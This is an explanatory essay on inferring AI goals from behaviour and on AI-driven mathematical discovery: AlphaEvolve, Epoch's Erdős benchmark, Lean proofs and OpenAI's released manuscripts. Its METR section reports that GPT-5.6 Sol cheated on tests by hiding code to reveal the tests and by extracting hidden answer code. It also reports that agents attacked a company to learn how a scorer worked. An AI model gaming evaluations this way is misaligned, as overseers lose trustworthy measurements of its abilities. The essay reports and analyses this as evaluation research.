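Their argument assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so she has nothing left to predict. But an observer normally has only a partial record of what the agent does. Saying that the boat wanted to do exactly what it did doesn't help her predict what it will do if someone moves the targets. Saying that it collects points does, though the prediction may be wrong.

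The explanation that the champion wants to lose and plans backwards is harder to dismiss, because it leads to the same predictions as the usual one in every game. The difference doesn't matter to someone betting on the result, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the champion get what she wants, which was the problem that interested Armstrong and Mindermann. They conclude that this person has to add assumptions about how people plan, which no amount of observation can provide.

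To avoid trivial goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider only goals about outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and exclude goals about the actions themselves. If an agent's own actions counted as its goal, any agent that never acts randomly would get the highest possible score, so they think it would be uninformative to measure a language model against the text it writes. They accept that someone still has to choose the outcomes. If that person leaves out the outcome the agent is pursuing, the score may be far too low.

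Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the problem is more fundamental, because nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They point out that in a grid with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. MEG is zero for both. This isn't a serious problem if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues say, because an empty grid provides none.

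Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Replacing the cheese with bread would rule out some of these, but an observer could always invent more distinctions. In practice, she only has to separate goals that would lead to different actions in the situations she wants to predict, though she may not know in advance which goals those are. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well past behaviour alone can predict an agent in a new environment.

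### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the choice of criterion greatly affected the result of a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The research group METR measures models by their 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

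METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would run on its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been trying mainly to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

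| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves four honestly, fails three without cheating and cheats successfully on three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the tester discards those attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Its 50 per cent horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, these differences in the rate produce large differences in the horizon.

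Discarding attempts in which a model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting such attempts as failures could underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the tasks honestly.

How to score a stolen answer depends on what someone wants to know. A customer who needs working software should count it as a failure, but a security team trying to keep the answers secret should count it as a success for the model, because getting past the protection takes skill that a program typing at random wouldn't have.

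METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far outside the range where it trusts its tasks. It judged that the model was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

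## Mathematics found by guessing and checking

The CoastRunners boat could score well without racing because its points only roughly matched what OpenAI wanted. In some mathematical problems, the score can match the goal much more closely. The kissing problem, for example, asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. On a table, six coins fit around a seventh. In three dimensions the answer is 12, but in most higher dimensions nobody knows it.

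Good arrangements are hard to find but easy to check because a computer only has to calculate the distances between balls. An arrangement of 500 balls has 124,750 pairs, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. A program can therefore make a huge number of guesses and keep the few that pass.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, guesses by writing computer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate. For the kissing problem, the evaluator could count the balls and reject any arrangement in which two overlap.

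AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle. It picks programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, and a language model writes modified versions. The evaluator runs and scores these. Only correct programs with top scores go into the database, where AlphaEvolve can pick them for the next round.

If the system kept only the highest-scoring programs, its database would soon fill up with near copies of one idea. AlphaEvolve avoids this by keeping several separate populations, or the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

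*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's early results included better methods for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and a record arrangement for the kissing problem in one particular dimension. In a larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors applied it to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several. The improvements are better evidence of discovery, because the known constructions may have been in the language model's training data.

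### Proposals, selection and the evaluator

A good result could come mostly from the model's proposals, from the selection, or from the person who wrote the evaluator. A combination lock shows how much an evaluator can contribute. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, so someone trying them in random order would need about five billion tries on average. If each dial clicked at the right digit, the same person could open the lock in at most 100 tries, without guessing any more cleverly.

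Selection alone can't do much. Checking 1,000 guesses instead of one raises the chance of success by a factor of at most 1,000, or about 10 bits. Further rounds help more than that only if the score rewards partial progress and the model can build on it.

Researchers usually measure how much one part of a system contributes with an ablation, in which they remove or replace that part and keep the rest. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a comparison that comes close to an ablation of the evolutionary loop. CodeEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, outperformed two other open-source systems on 6 of 9 problems under matched settings and budgets, so the design of the loop seems to matter. It also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems, but those runs weren't matched, so they are weak evidence about which part made the difference.

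The human contribution can be large. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, which is like working out where to put the clicks in the lock example.

### Counting the failures

An impressive hit has to be judged against the number of tries. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent tries will produce at least one success 63 per cent of the time:

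1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63

Someone who sees only the success may greatly overrate the program. But random typing would not produce a long proof in any realistic number of tries. With 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 characters. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them were valid proofs of the theorem, a billion billion random texts would have about a 1 in 10²²² chance of including one.

Random typing is therefore too easy a baseline. Comparing models on the same problems with the same budget is more informative, but it requires a record of every problem they tried. AI companies usually haven't provided one. When OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model in August 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the model had also failed on other major problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that the company didn't disclose how many.

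### Sixty-eight open problems

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a test that counts every failure. It uses problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a list of these problems, of which 652 are still open according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). For the test, Bloom picked 68 that he thought especially difficult and interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

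In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They could write, test and rewrite until they reached a limit, so a single attempt could contain many guesses and checks.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because Astra overspent, using $405 to solve it. Astra was able to overspend because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices, so the meter used those of a cheaper model.

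They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

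The original score of two against zero is weak evidence that Astra was better than the other models. If all five were equally good and two solutions were found by luck, the same model would find both one time in five. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for under $300, while the other four models each failed on both.

All the models had the same tools, so the difference probably comes from the models themselves. The tools, which included helper agents and an offline library of 476,000 papers, may not have contributed much. On an earlier set of open conjectures, neither of these additions had improved on a basic agent.

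Astra attempted 56 of the other 63 problems between two and five times each, 172 attempts in all, and solved none of them. It may still have been capable of solving some. If it had a one in three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time.

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems. The cheapest success cost $47, so someone who heard only about that one would underestimate the cost of solving an important open problem.

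Two of the results also contradicted what the people who posed the questions had expected. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of *n* numbers, the largest could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra's got the largest number down to about 22 per cent of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that this percentage can be made as small as anyone likes, though its proof doesn't show how big the sets have to be.

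In Problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite network of points and lines existed. Astra proved that no such network exists. Bloom could be surprised by these answers yet confident they were correct, because they had passed the check.

### What a Lean proof establishes

The final check in Epoch's test is hard to cheat. A program called Comparator requires the submitted theorem to be identical to Epoch's own copy, so a model can't pass by proving a similar one. Comparator also rejects any proof that adds assumptions or changes the definitions, and then verifies the whole proof from scratch. The researchers still have to trust the checking software.

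A model can also find a correct argument but fail the check because it can't write the argument in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another well-known Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

A proof that passes Lean's check shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which can considerably change the number of problems counted as solved. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, and only four of the problems were unambiguously solved. Some of the others were variants or parts of a larger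 question.

The Lean proof may also differ from the proof that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a Lean proof that passed. The check therefore showed that the theorem was true without testing the original argument.

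Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One step in the written paper claims a stronger bound than the corresponding step in Lean, and another uses a substantially different argument from the Lean version. The researchers do not say whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

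Lean doesn't check whether a result is interesting or original either. It would accept a proof that 7 × 8 = 56, which doesn't meet Boden's requirement that a creative idea be new, surprising and valuable. Even a proof of an important open problem may contain few new ideas. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August announcement used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The theorems could still be new, since mathematicians often solve open problems by combining known methods, but experts need time to work out how much of a proof is original.

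### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, claiming results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, or about 9 per cent. The real success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It could also be lower, because OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63 per cent of the 372 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), and some of those may be wrong.

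The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each published result cost about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000. The top of this range is close to the $10,000 per solution in Epoch's benchmark run.

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. The rest depend on human checking, which soon found errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They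 also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

At the end of November, the share with Lean proofs was still about 42 per cent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times says the group hadn't endorsed them.

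Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond when asked. A model's task is much easier if it can choose its question after finding an answer.

Epoch's list doesn't have this weakness, because Bloom chose the problems in August, when all of them were open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. This is good evidence that the model can solve hard problems that somebody else chose, but it doesn't show how much help the model had. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it published the prompts for only ten proofs. Sutherland advises treating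 that claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's output for two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so nobody else outside OpenAI can check it yet.
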